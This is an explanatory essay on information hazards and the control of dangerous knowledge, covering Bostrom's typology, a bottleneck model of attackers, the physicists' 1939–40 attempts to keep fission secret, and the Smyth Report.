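# Information hazards and the control of dangerous knowledge, from nuclear secrecy to AI

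## What an information hazard is, and the argument for controlling knowledge

An information hazard is a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Standard examples are the blueprint of a nuclear weapon and the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, though the term also covers minor cases, such as the ending of a film. Later writers quote the definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011).

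Attempts to control dangerous knowledge are much older than the term "information hazard". Physicists tried to keep some results on nuclear fission out of the journals in 1939 and 1940. The United States later made the design of nuclear weapons secret by law, biologists argued in 2012 over whether to print two experiments on bird flu, and AI companies now build models that refuse some questions. These efforts rest on the assumption that a would-be attacker lacks information. But a weapon also takes skill, materials and often an organisation to bring them together, and if an attacker cannot get the materials, hiding the design adds little safety. Whether the obstacle is information, skill or materials is a question of fact, and the answer may differ for a bomb, a virus and a computer attack.

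### What the definition covers

Bostrom limits the idea to true information. False information can also do harm, since a patient may take a carcinogenic drug because someone has called it safe, but he regards many of those harms as obvious and sets them aside. He also excludes commands, such as a dictator's order to invade, which cause great damage without anyone learning a dangerous fact.

Some people use "information hazard" only for knowledge that harms whoever has it. Convergence Analysis, a research group concerned with large-scale risks, argues that such knowledge is only one subset of information hazards, and that the most worrying cases also harm many other people. The group stresses that an information hazard is a risk of harm, so a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology is one even if the technology later proves safe. Where nobody has a specific reason to expect harm from a finding,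 the group prefers "potential information hazard", since otherwise the term would apply to all of biology.

Bostrom's 2011 paper catalogues harms that information can cause. He does not try to establish how common or serious they are, or how they compare with the benefits of information, and he says that anyone who wants a considered view on policy would have to address those questions first. He therefore reaches no conclusion for or against secrecy in any particular case.

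### Data, ideas and attention

A *data hazard* comes from specific details. Bostrom's examples are a pathogen's genetic sequence and a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. Someone who gets hold of either can skip work they would otherwise have to do.

An *idea hazard* needs no such details. The idea that a fission reaction could drive a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared team needs, because the team can work out the rest. Sometimes proof that something is possible is enough to make imitation more likely. A state that uses a weapon openly reveals that it works, even if the design stays secret. Before 1945, a government considering a bomb programme had to reckon with the chance that its money would produce nothing. After Hiroshima, it knew that a bomb could be built.

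An *attention hazard* can arise even from facts that are already published, because drawing attention to them can help an attacker choose among the many ways to do harm. If a country's experts talk constantly about defence against viruses, an attacker may conclude that viruses would be more effective than explosives or chemicals. The more accurately people who work on defence identify a society's worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy.

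There are at least two possible historical cases, both described in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018). According to the paper, Japan took the public renunciation of biological weapons in the 1925 Geneva Protocol as a sign that Western powers thought such weapons useful, and went on to develop and use its own. The paper also says that al-Qaeda began its biological programme because American officials had voiced concern about bioterrorism. Both claims are about motive, which is hard to establish from outside, but they describe the kind of response the theory predicts.

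Bostrom sorts hazards by how information travels, as data, ideas or attention, and also by their effects. Two of the tyes he sorts by effect bear directly on weapons. One is the *enemy hazard*, the risk that a rival learns something and grows stronger. The rival often learns it from the country it threatens, because military research produces designs that spies can steal and tactics that observers can copy. Bostrom suggests that the United States might be better off not pursuing weapons that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, because it depends on electronics more than its adversaries do. He also describes how a country with a large lead could lose by hurrying. If it can keep secrets for only about one generation of weapons, inventing faster doesn't widen its lead, and both sides get more destructive weapons sooner.

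A *development hazard* arises when progress in a field gives people dangerous new capabilities, whoever their rivals happen to be. Bostrom's example is again the bomb. Many physicists who had entered their profession for the joy of discovery found themselves complicit in the deaths of perhaps 200,000 people. Some of these physicists had contributed through basic research, with no weapon in mind. Bostrom thinks their innocence was perhaps excusable at the time but would not be now. He has the same worry about biology, where machines that synthesise DNA keep improving and the genomes of several very dangerous pathogens are public. He concedes that the line between enemy and development hazards is vague.

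The rest of the typology covers stolen trade secrets, insurance markets that collapse when one side knows too much, embarrassment, bad role models, spoiled endings, and computer systems that fail when someone gives them the wrong input.

Much of the disputed knowledge is *dual-use*, meaning that it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Research on a virus with pandemic potential helps both people designing countermeasures and people seeking a weapon. Lewis and colleagues argue that no one could list the purely dangerous biology and leave the rest unrestricted, because harmless-looking findings can help an attacker and alarming ones can prompt a defence. Public health bodies use the related term "dual-use information risks". *Unmet Expectations*, a 2025 survey of life scientists that follows a World Health Organization framework, applies it to the risk that shared research makes accidental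 or deliberate misuse of biological agents easier. The survey distinguishes this from the risk that an agent escapes from a laboratory and the risk that someone uses a laboratory's material to hurt people.

### What to do about a hazard

Bostrom writes that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to do nothing. The benefits of information may outweigh its harms by so much that societies still invest too little in finding and spreading it, and ignorance is often more dangerous. When action is needed, a funder can invest less in a particular line of research. If the danger comes from partial knowledge, the remedy may be more information. In other cases, it helps to choose carefully the format and setting in which information is shared. Bans, censorship and secrecy are also among the options.

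Bostrom ends by describing two general attitudes and does not choose between them. Under the first, universities would stop automatically praising truth-seeking, and outsiders would help decide which fields to promote or obstruct, since scholars are biased in favour of their own. Under the second, people should stay loyal to free inquiry even while they admit that some truths do harm, because it has done so much good and attempts to steer it are so dangerous. He adds that perhaps the strongest reason for the second attitude is itself an information hazard, namely that each convenient exception weakens the fragile norms of honest inquiry.

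Suppression can also draw attention to the secret. An adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that the idea is valuable and work harder on it. Bostrom's example is Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, in his view a rather dull book, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Secrecy also benefits the people who administer it. Relying on an essay by an engineer, Bostrom notes that policies restricting information have often served special interests.

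### Kantrowitz's case for openness

In *The Weapon of Openness*, the engineer Arthur Kantrowitz (1989) argues against secrecy about military technology during a long peacetime rivalry. He thinks an open society gains more from openness in such a rivalry than its adversary does. He accepts secrecy in war and for facts such as the position of submarines. The title comes from a remark by the physicist Niels Bohr, who thought that openness should be a democracy's best weapon.

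Kantrowitz bases the argument on how people correct mistakes. He separates ordinary errors, which anyone can fix without embarrassing a powerful person, from "cherished" errors, which powerful people protect for the sake of money, politics or prestige. In open science, critics attack cherished errors in journals and at meetings. In a secret project, the dispute becomes political, and the side with more influence wins, whatever the technical merits. Secrecy also holds back new ideas. An inventor whose superiors dislike a proposal would normally win support outside the hierarchy first, which is much harder to do in a secret project.

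Kantrowitz also argues that secrecy corrupts officials, who discover that classification can hide waste and help them win quarrels with other agencies. Colleagues see that this works and that nobody gets punished for it, so the habit spreads. He thinks secret science succeeded in the Second World War because the habit spreads slowly, so new organisations full of people used to open science can use secrecy well for a short time. As a remedy, he proposed unclassified research programmes, separate from the secret ones, on the science behind disputed weapons such as the missile defences that the Reagan administration was planning.

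Kantrowitz himself warns that researchers start out biased towards openness because their careers depend on publication. *Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness*, a sympathetic review on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that he gives few concrete examples and fewer sources. Private companies also develop products in secret, and they do not seem to deteriorate as his theory predicts secret government projects will. A commenter on the review, Greg, added that agencies and defence contractors have done secret work for decades without becoming dramatically worse between the 1950s and the 1980s. The reviewer and the commenter agreed that the argument depends on whether the harm from secrecy grows year by year or stays about the same. If it grows, every secret programme eventually does more harm than good, but if it stays level, a government may reasonably accept it. Neither of them had data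 to settle the question.

The argument has another gap. Kantrowitz compares how fast two states invent things, but a terrorist group is not trying to out-invent anybody. One published result may be all it needs, and the slow decay of a rival's bureaucracy does nothing to prevent that. Lewis and colleagues therefore ask which form of disclosure most favours good actors over bad ones, instead of choosing between openness and secrecy. Often the answer is ordinary publication. In other cases it might be checking who gets access, or publishing a finding without drawing attention to its misuse.

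### Four conditions for control

The argument for control now has a definite shape. To justify keeping a piece of knowledge from people, four things have to hold:

1. The information would help someone do serious harm.
2. It is not already available, and nobody is about to rediscover it.
3. The lack of it is what holds that person back.
4. Control costs less than the harm that it prevents.

The cited writers make these four points separately, and the selection and order are this report's own. The argument fails if any one of the four fails.

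Whether information leads to serious harm depends partly on who can use it. Lewis and colleagues observe that only something like a state can build a nuclear weapon, even with perfect knowledge, whereas one person can exploit a flaw in a bank's software. The size of the worst outcome matters too. They judge that a newly found toxin would at worst become a weapon of terror, while a smallpox virus that evaded the vaccine would threaten civilisation. They therefore ask for stronger reasons before anyone publishes work relevant to such a virus.

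Lewis and colleagues hold that information is high-risk only if it adds significantly to the capacity for harm that widely available information already provides. This is hard to judge because adversaries differ in how likely they are to discover a result themselves. If they are few and sophisticated, they probably already know an easy result or soon will, so publishing it mainly helps defenders. If they are numerous and unskilled, most of them may never discover even an easy result on their own.

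Secrets also leak, and the chance of a leak rises with the number of people who could publish. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom applies to this problem what he and others call the *unilateralist's curse*. If each of many people can act alone, someone will probably act, even when most of them think it unwise. Suppose twenty researchers know a dangerous result and each independently has a 5 percent chance of publishing it. The chance that all twenty stay silent is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36 percent, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 64 percent.

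In a well-known thought experiment in the same paper, Bostrom imagines a world in which an atomic bomb could be made from common household materials. A real bomb needs kilograms of highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either one is hard and costs a great deal. In the imagined world, lack of information would be the only barrier, and he thinks it would soon fall. The government might ban nuclear physics, but expelled students would guess the reason, employees would let details slip, and scientists abroad would discover the secret for themselves. He concludes that censorship is at best a stopgap. Perversely, control of information looks most necessary where it is least likely to last. In the actual world, the difficulty of getting the material has done much to keep people from building nuclear weapons.

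A *bottleneck* is the missing requirement that does most to keep an actor from succeeding. It can be information, skill, materials or organisation. Analysts now look for bottlenecks deliberately. *Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies* (2024) explains that the framework in *Biodefense in an Age of Synthetic Biology*, a US National Academies study for the Department of Defense, helps users identify bottlenecks and barriers. Lewis and colleagues argue that when a project needs several pieces of information, the piece that is hardest to discover is the most hazardous, because having it removes the most difficulty. That piece may be *tacit knowledge* rather than an experimental result. Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that people learn by doing or from one another and that is hard to write down. Scientific papers seldom convey it, so a person can read everything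 in print about a technique and still fail at it. Information can also substitute for other things an attacker lacks, which makes it especially useful to attackers with few other resources.

The harm done by controlling knowledge is easy to overlook. In 2013 researchers reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise, and they withheld its genetic sequence. According to Lewis and colleagues, this meant that far fewer groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their results contradicted the original report on both the toxin's novelty and the effect of the antitoxins. Withholding the sequence had delayed the discovery that the toxin was less dangerous than it seemed.

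A broader doubt is how much harm there is for control to prevent. The economist Robin Hanson, replying to Bostrom in a post also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more damage over time, whether with guns, germs or computers. He also worried that reasoning from very unlikely catastrophes will lead to bad policy, just as lawyers say that extreme cases make bad law. Bostrom does not claim to have shown that the world is vulnerable in this way. Hanson's demand for evidence is fair, but a lack of such data does not show that a given piece of knowledge is harmless.

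### A model of the chain

In *Who Should We Fear More*, Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson (2020) modeled bottlenecks mathematically to find out whether a biological attack is more likely to come from the many actors with few resources or the few with a great deal of power. In their model, an attacker must pass several independent steps to get from intention to attack. The chance of passing each step rises with the attacker's power along an S-shaped curve, so weak actors nearly always fail, strong ones nearly always succeed, and the chance climbs steeply in between. Power follows a power law, so there are a great many weak actors and a handful of very strong ones.

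Because the steps are independent, their probabilities multiply, so each added step reduces a weak actor's chance of success by a larger proportion than a strong actor's. In an invented example, a strong actor passes each step with probability 0.9, a weak one passes with probability 0.5, and there are twenty weak actors for every strong one. With one step, the expected number of successes is ten for the twenty weak actors combined and 0.9 for the strong one. With six steps, it is about 0.3 for the weak actors and 0.5 for the strong one. Sandberg and Nelson find the same general pattern. If an attack happens, the attacker is probably a powerful one, but as the number of steps falls, weaker actors can quickly overtake stronger ones as the likely source. When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest step limits every actor the most.

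A second invented example shows why. Suppose that a small group needs knowledge, skill and materials, and that its chances of getting them are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. Its chance of success is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.001, so on average one in a thousand such groups would succeed. Now suppose that someone gives the group one or more of the three.

| What the group gets free | Knowledge | Skill | Materials | Chance of success |
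|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Knowledge | 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Skill | 0.2 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Materials | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Knowledge and skill | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Making knowledge freely available multiplies the chance by five, and making materials freely available multiplies it by twenty. When a factor rises from *p* to 1, the product is multiplied by 1/*p*, so the smallest factor leaves the most room for improvement. Materials are therefore the bottleneck in this example. A smaller proportional increase affects the product equally whichever factor it applies to, since doubling any of the three doubles the product.

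The third condition, that lack of the information is what holds the person back, is a matter of degree. Secrecy keeps the group's chance of success at 0.001 instead of letting it rise to 0.005, and that fivefold difference is worth having even though materials are the larger obstacle. But if public sources had already raised the knowledge factor to 0.9, hiding the rest would lower the chance of success by only a tenth. And if the group had no chance of getting the materials, its knowledge would make no difference.

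Real factors are also less independent than these. People who know the theory have often had practical training too, and a rich organisation can hire for both, so a single average for each factor doesn't show the few groups that are strong in all of them.

The last row of the table matters most for newer sources of help. A printed design mainly supplies knowledge, but a good teacher, who can look at a failed attempt and suggest what went wrong, may also raise skill. The two gains multiply, so a fivefold gain and a tenfold gain together make success fifty times as likely, which is a bigger improvement than free materials would bring. Researchers call the benefit people get from an AI model *uplift*, meaning how much better they do at a task with the model than with other resources, usually the internet. Recent trials have tried to measure uplift in biology. Even with a perfect teacher, though,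 the group in the example would fail nineteen times in twenty, because it would still have to find the materials.

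## The physicists who tried to keep fission secret, 1939 to 1940

In the eighteen months after the discovery of nuclear fission, physicists tried twice to persuade one another to stop publishing results that might lead to an atomic bomb. They had no legal power to enforce secrecy. The first attempt failed in April 1939, when a French team would not join. The second began in the spring of 1940 and kept nearly all sensitive American work on fission out of print. Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) reconstructs both attempts from the participants' papers and from interviews.

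### Szilard's early warning

The campaign for secrecy was largely the work of Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to England from Nazi persecution. In 1933 he began to wonder whether an atom of some element, when struck by one particle, might emit two. Those two could strike two more atoms, and so on, in a *chain reaction* that could release enormous energy. In 1934 Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep it secret, warning that it might lead to bombs of unheard-of power.

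Weart treats the patent as an attempt to control how others used the idea. But the historian Alex Wellerstein thinks that Szilard mainly wanted British officials to examine the idea and pay for research, and that he never expected a patent to stop the Germans (Katja Grace, *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, 2014).

In 1935 Szilard went further and proposed to F. A. Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, that nuclear physicists share results "in the dangerous zone" only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They suspected Szilard was after money because he took out patents, and they thought secrecy would deprive science of open criticism. They also thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. Wellerstein points out that the patent depended on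 a nuclear process that nobody had observed, so colleagues could reasonably take Szilard for a crank.

### From the first letter to the telegram

In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, heard about *fission*, the splitting of a uranium nucleus in two when a neutron hits it. It looked like the process he needed for a chain reaction, provided that each split released enough neutrons. Enrico Fermi, who had just reached Columbia University from Italy, doubted that it would. When Szilard suggested secrecy, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the remote possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming one would happen and taking precautions.

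On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose Paris laboratory was the most likely to make the same measurements. In the letter, which survives, he said that physicists in New York were discussing whether to keep findings on neutron emission out of the journals, because a chain reaction might make possible bombs that would be especially dangerous "in the hands of certain governments". They had not decided anything, and he hoped there would be too few neutrons to worry about. He added that he might need to send a cable in a few weeks, and that the letter would help Joliot understand it.

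Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning that he was working on fission but not that anyone wanted to keep it secret. When no cable followed, Joliot and his collaborators Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski assumed that the Americans had dropped the idea, and in mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They were writing up their results on 15 March, the day German troops occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia, and sent the papers to the *Physical Review* the next day. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi disliked the idea intensely but accepted the majority's wish and asked the journal to delay printing.

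When the French paper arrived, Fermi concluded that there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the decisive figure, the number of neutrons per fission. He argued that if the Americans held out, Joliot would have to give in, because they would see his results without sharing theirs. Fermi and Szilard put the question to George Pegram, the senior physicist who looked after the Columbia group, and he took some time to answer.

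Meanwhile Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist who knew Halban well, cabled him a definite plan on 31 March. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had found what first, but the journals would not print them until it was clear that no harm would follow. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Weisskopf also cabled the British physicist Patrick Blackett, and Eugene Wigner, a friend of Szilard's, wrote to Paul Dirac. Blackett and John Cockcroft promptly promised support and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington agreed to withhold its future papers. Niels Bohr, who was visiting the United States, doubted both that fission could make a devastating bomb and that anyone could hide it from military experts, but he went along.

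### Why Joliot refused

Around 5 April the French replied that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had already told the press about neutrons detected by Richard Roberts's group in Washington. Szilard answered that Roberts had seen only delayed neutrons, a harmless side effect, and that Roberts's group had promised to cooperate. Joliot cabled back that he had studied the question and favored publishing. On 7 April his team sent *Nature* an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real prospect. Pegram decided that secrecy was hopeless, and the Columbia papers went to press too.

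The French physicists later recalled several reasons for the refusal. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy with secrecy. His team thought, correctly for the designs people then imagined, that a bomb was many years away, while industrial power from uranium was much closer. If rivals published first, the French might lose credit for the work and the money to develop that power. They also doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact, especially one that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees loosely attached to the Columbia group. Even if everyone kept it, manuscripts circulating among four countries would probably reach Germany and the Soviet Union, where physicists surely knew already that chain reactions mattered.

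Joliot gave a shorter explanation at the time. On 19 April he wrote to Szilard that he understood the American reasons and supported an agreement in principle, but that it would have to cover every laboratory likely to take up the question. He added that others were plainly working on it and that journals and newspapers had already explained how much energy was at stake. He said these were his only reasons. A physicist writing to a rival had little cause to mention priority or funding, so the later recollections are probably closer to the full story. Henry Smyth, in the US government's official account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), instead blames a single letter in the *Physical Review*, submitted before all the Americans had joined the pact.

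The French estimate had quick effects. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn the government and began experiments with uranium. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote separately to the War Office. Weart thinks the paper set off official research in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

### The unilateralist's curse

Joliot may simply have been the one man who misjudged the danger. His case seems to fit the unilateralist's curse, which Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When any member of a group can release information alone, the member who thinks best of releasing it decides for everyone. The group will therefore release too much, even if every member is unbiased and wants only the common good.

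In their model, publication has some true value, which is negative if publishing does more harm than good. Each of *N* holders estimates that value with an independent random error and publishes if the estimate is above zero. If each holder has a chance *p* of mistaking a harmful publication for a good one, the chance that at least one of them publishes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. When the harm is as large as one standard deviation of the error, *p* is about 0.16, and the chance that at least one holder publishes is 29 percent with two holders, about half with four, and 82 percent with ten.

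Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position make themselves less willing to act alone. They can pool their evidence, demand a higher expected benefit before acting, or defer to a vote while keeping their own opinion. Fermi deferred to a vote in March 1939. He thought secrecy was wrong, but he was outvoted and asked the journal to delay publication. Joliot consulted only his own team, though most of the physicists Szilard's friends approached in America and Britain were willing to delay.

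The model fits badly in other ways. Only two groups, at Columbia and in Paris, had made the crucial measurement, and the curse is fairly weak when two groups hold the information. Joliot was not an outlier in judgement either, because Fermi and Bohr also thought a bomb was remote and secrecy futile. The French also had their own interests in publishing, whereas the model assumes that everyone cares only about the common good.

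The most serious mismatch is that the model treats the value of publishing as independent of what other laboratories do, whereas for Joliot it depended on them. If another laboratory was going to publish anyway, his team would lose the credit by staying silent and protect nobody. If a pact needs ten laboratories and each has a 90 percent chance of keeping it, the chance that all ten do is only about 35 percent. Joliot's doubts were reasonable on the evidence he had. He had no letter in favour of the pact from Fermi, Bohr or any leading American, and Fermi's only letter to him read like one from a competitor about to publish.

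Bostrom and colleagues extend the curse to cases where one member can spoil a project that needs everyone, and a secrecy pact is such a project. But Joliot lacked assurance about what other people would do, and more humility about his own estimate would not have supplied it. Some assurance did exist by early April, when the British were ready to help and Szilard had told him of the promise from Washington. Weart judges that the scheme came "within an inch of success". That may be generous, since the pact would also have had to survive Fermi's reluctance and Pegram's hesitation.

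Bostrom and colleagues offer a different example from the same year. The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that fission could cause an explosion and kept quiet, but confided in colleagues when war broke out. They write that he single-handedly set off the British bomb project by doing so. Thomson had warned the government months earlier, so Rotblat's decision cannot have mattered as much as they claim. They also concede that lone dissenters have often done good, and mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. But they reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures.

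### The review committee of 1940

When war began in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans kept publishing. In July, Szilard had written to Joliot that the really dangerous questions had not yet come up, so it might still be possible to form "a second line of defense". In February 1940 he finished a long paper concluding that a nuclear reactor would probably work, and asked the *Physical Review* to hold it. He also persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student who worked with Fermi, to withhold a doctoral thesis that was already in proof.

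The government's uranium committee would not take responsibility for keeping fission research secret. At its meeting in late April, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves. Szilard saw that self-censorship would most hurt young scientists who had not yet made a reputation, and he proposed a fund to compensate them.

In May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper arguing that uranium in a reactor would turn into a new element, now called plutonium, that could also undergo fission. Turner did not realise that he had described the easiest route to a bomb, but he agreed to delay publication. Then, on 15 June, the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley that reported the first step of the same process. Voluntary silence depends on scientists recognising which results are dangerous, and McMillan and Abelson had not connected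 their work with fission. Other scientists, including some in Britain, protested against the letter's publication.

By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had found a better way to control publication. Smyth dates his proposal to a meeting of the National Research Council in April 1940, while Weart puts it around the beginning of June. Breit wrote to journal editors and asked them to send him any paper on fission that might be unsafe to publish. He circulated each paper to a small subcommittee, which included Pegram and Wigner, and then told the editor whether to print it. The subcommittee's parent committee covered every field of possible military interest. Breit told the editors that he expected the withheld papers to appear eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

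The scheme remained voluntary, but it no longer depended on every laboratory trusting all the others. Nearly all important American physics papers went through one journal, so a few editors could make it work. The war also helped. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but German troops were now overrunning France. Within weeks the subcommittee had stopped all the sensitive papers it saw. Smyth calls the scheme very successful, though he adds that war work soon absorbed most physicists and left hardly any papers to review.

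Wellerstein told Grace that this arrangement gradually grew into the military secrecy of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Those who began the arrangement expected it to be temporary.

### What the secrecy caught

No single discovery was the secret of the bomb. Weart lists the main discoveries and notes which became public. In the upper part of his list, all the dates before 1940 fall before secrecy became effective.

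| Discovery | When and where | Published at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| Particles can make ordinary elements radioactive | 1934, France and Italy | Yes |
| Neutrons split uranium | December 1938, Germany, Denmark and Sweden | Yes |
| Fission releases neutrons, two or three at a time | March 1939, United States and France | Yes |
| The rare isotope uranium-235 is the part that splits | March 1939, United States | Yes |
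| A reactor can work if a suitable moderator exists | June 1939 to February 1940, United States, France, Germany and Soviet Union | No |
| Carbon is a suitable moderator | Spring 1940, United States | No |
| Reactors can make plutonium | Spring 1940, United States | No |
| Enough uranium-235 for a bomb can be separated | Spring 1940, Britain | No |

The discoveries already published were enough to interest a government, so secrecy came too late to contain the idea hazard. Secrecy did withhold guidance about which routes would work, though some of that was also hard to protect. Groups in four countries independently worked out that a reactor was possible, so hiding Szilard's paper could delay others but not stop them from reaching the same conclusion.

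### Did the missing carbon figure mislead Germany?

A *moderator* slows neutrons so that they split uranium more readily, and it must absorb very few of them. In spring 1940 Anderson and Fermi found that carbon absorbs few enough that it might work as a moderator. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement. Fermi lost his temper, but he complied when Pegram also asked him to. German physicists later measured a much higher absorption, so they gave up on carbon and turned to heavy water, but they never got enough of it. Weart therefore suggests that publishing the American measurement "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war.

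Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, give good reasons to doubt this. They translated the German reports and recalculated the measurements with modern data. In reports to the German army in 1939 and 1940, Werner Heisenberg had already predicted a carbon absorption of 3.0 millibarns, the same value that Fermi later found and withheld. Physicists use millibarns to measure the likelihood of a nuclear reaction. Fermi's experiment was flawed, and he probably got a nearly correct number by luck, since a repeat in 1942 gave 4.9.

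Walther Bothe tested Heisenberg's prediction in January 1941 and got about 7.5. His graphite contained boron, a strong neutron absorber that a colleague's earlier analysis had missed. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, detected the boron a few months later. The army distributed reports only to people who needed them, and Bothe apparently never learned of Hanle's result directly. But the army knew of the impurity when it reviewed the project in February 1942, and it rejected carbon because it thought industry could not make anything purer.

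On this account, Germany lacked suitable material. American physicists were also close to giving up on graphite until they found an unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania in the winter of 1941–42. They then got top wartime priority for hundreds of tons of graphite. German imports of American coke had stopped in January 1940, and steelmakers needed whatever coke remained.

The case is strong but incomplete. Few of the German manufacturer's internal records survive, and one of its managers said in 1947 that it could have supplied a small amount of purer graphite in 1940. If Fermi's figure had been published, Bothe might also have blamed his sample rather than carbon itself. Still, a small amount would not have been enough to build a reactor, and the American figure would not have shown the Germans where to find better coke. The evidence from Park and colleagues makes it unlikely that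 withholding the measurement decided the outcome.

Weart adds that the figure might have redirected Soviet scientists, who also neglected carbon at first. A lack of uranium would also have stopped them. A graphite reactor would have needed far more than they could obtain during the war, according to a 1995 review of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books.

### Did the silence alert the Soviet Union?

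The best-known example of secrecy revealing what it was meant to hide comes from this episode. In the account given by the Linda Hall Library, a science library, the young Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov searched foreign journals for articles on fission in 1942 and found that publication had stopped. He inferred that the Western powers and Germany were working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

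The first half of the story is well supported. Holloway reports that Flerov noticed the missing American papers and wrote to Stalin in April 1942. But Flerov already wanted the work to resume. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* describes a seminar in Kazan where he argued for it and a letter with pages of calculations to his former supervisor, Igor Kurchatov. The missing papers made him more determined and gave him a good argument for resuming the work.

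The evidence that Flerov's letter moved Stalin is much weaker. The museum says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it, and Holloway's reviewer doubts that the letter alone would have made a difference. Soviet intelligence had meanwhile obtained a secret British report concluding that a bomb was feasible. Another review, *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, cites Soviet archives for the claim that Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, first brought the Allied plans to Stalin's attention in early 1942. Flerov may have helped, since an archive's note on a letter by Kurchatov credits both Soviet scientists and intelligence reports with prodding Stalin. By 1942 the United States was at war, and its physicists would have stopped publishing even without Breit.

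Soviet officials heard of uranium's military potential without having to infer it from physicists' silence. In February 1941 Maslov, a physicist from Kharkov, proposed military work on uranium in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*, basing his case on recent papers, most of them foreign. According to the Wilson Center's *Conclusion on Proposal of Maslov and Spinel*, leading Soviet scientists thought the scheme impractical, and the government started no military programme that year. Stalin authorised new research in September 1942. According to Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, he made it a high-priority industrial effort only in August 1945, after the Americans had destroyed Hiroshima.

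## The law that makes nuclear knowledge secret from birth, and the Progressive magazine case

On 12 August 1945, six days after the destruction of Hiroshima, the US War Department published what became known as the Smyth Report, an official history of the bomb project by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth. Until then, American nuclear secrecy had rested first on the goodwill of physicists and editors, and then on wartime army orders. Neither was likely to last in peacetime, and within a year Congress passed a law under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it. The government has gone to court only once to enforce that law against a private party who refused to comply, when it sued The Progressive, a small political magazine, in 1979.

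### What Smyth was allowed to tell

Smyth wrote that citizens could take responsibility for national policy only if they understood the subject, and that the country's scientists and engineers could explain it to them. In the foreword, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, threatened severe penalties under the Espionage Act for anyone who disclosed or obtained more information without permission. *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2012) sets the two statements side by side.

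Groves supported publication because he thought it would protect secrets. Stan Norris explains in a comment on Wellerstein's post that thousands of people were about to leave the project and needed to know what they could say. Groves also asked Smyth to name more scientists, because people who felt denied credit might reveal secrets while claiming it. One of the people weighing the decision called publication the "lesser evil" in a diary quoted by JF Ptak Science Books (2008).

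Smyth at first wrote down everything, expecting cuts. Officials then drew up criteria for what to leave out, and Groves's adviser Richard Tolman checked the final draft against them paragraph by paragraph, as Smyth recalled in a piece for the International Atomic Energy Agency. President Truman made the final decision. An April 1945 letter from Smyth to Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, shows Groves's reasoning. The report could include basic nuclear physics but had to leave out metallurgy and much of the chemistry, because the average scientist could hardly do that work without supplies he had no way to get. Smyth admitted that he was "not entirely clear how this criterion should be applied".

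The criterion makes sense as a test of what outsiders could rediscover, even though hiding work they cannot do may seem pointless. A physicist with ordinary equipment could work out the physics alone, so hiding it would gain little time. But only someone who already had plutonium could learn how to work with it, so the government could expect the shortage of materials to keep that knowledge rare as well as make a bomb hard to build.

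The rule also gave readers an unbalanced picture of the project. The published book has only two paragraphs on Hanford, the plutonium works that consumed a fifth of the project's resources. Chemists and metallurgists sent Smyth angry letters for years.

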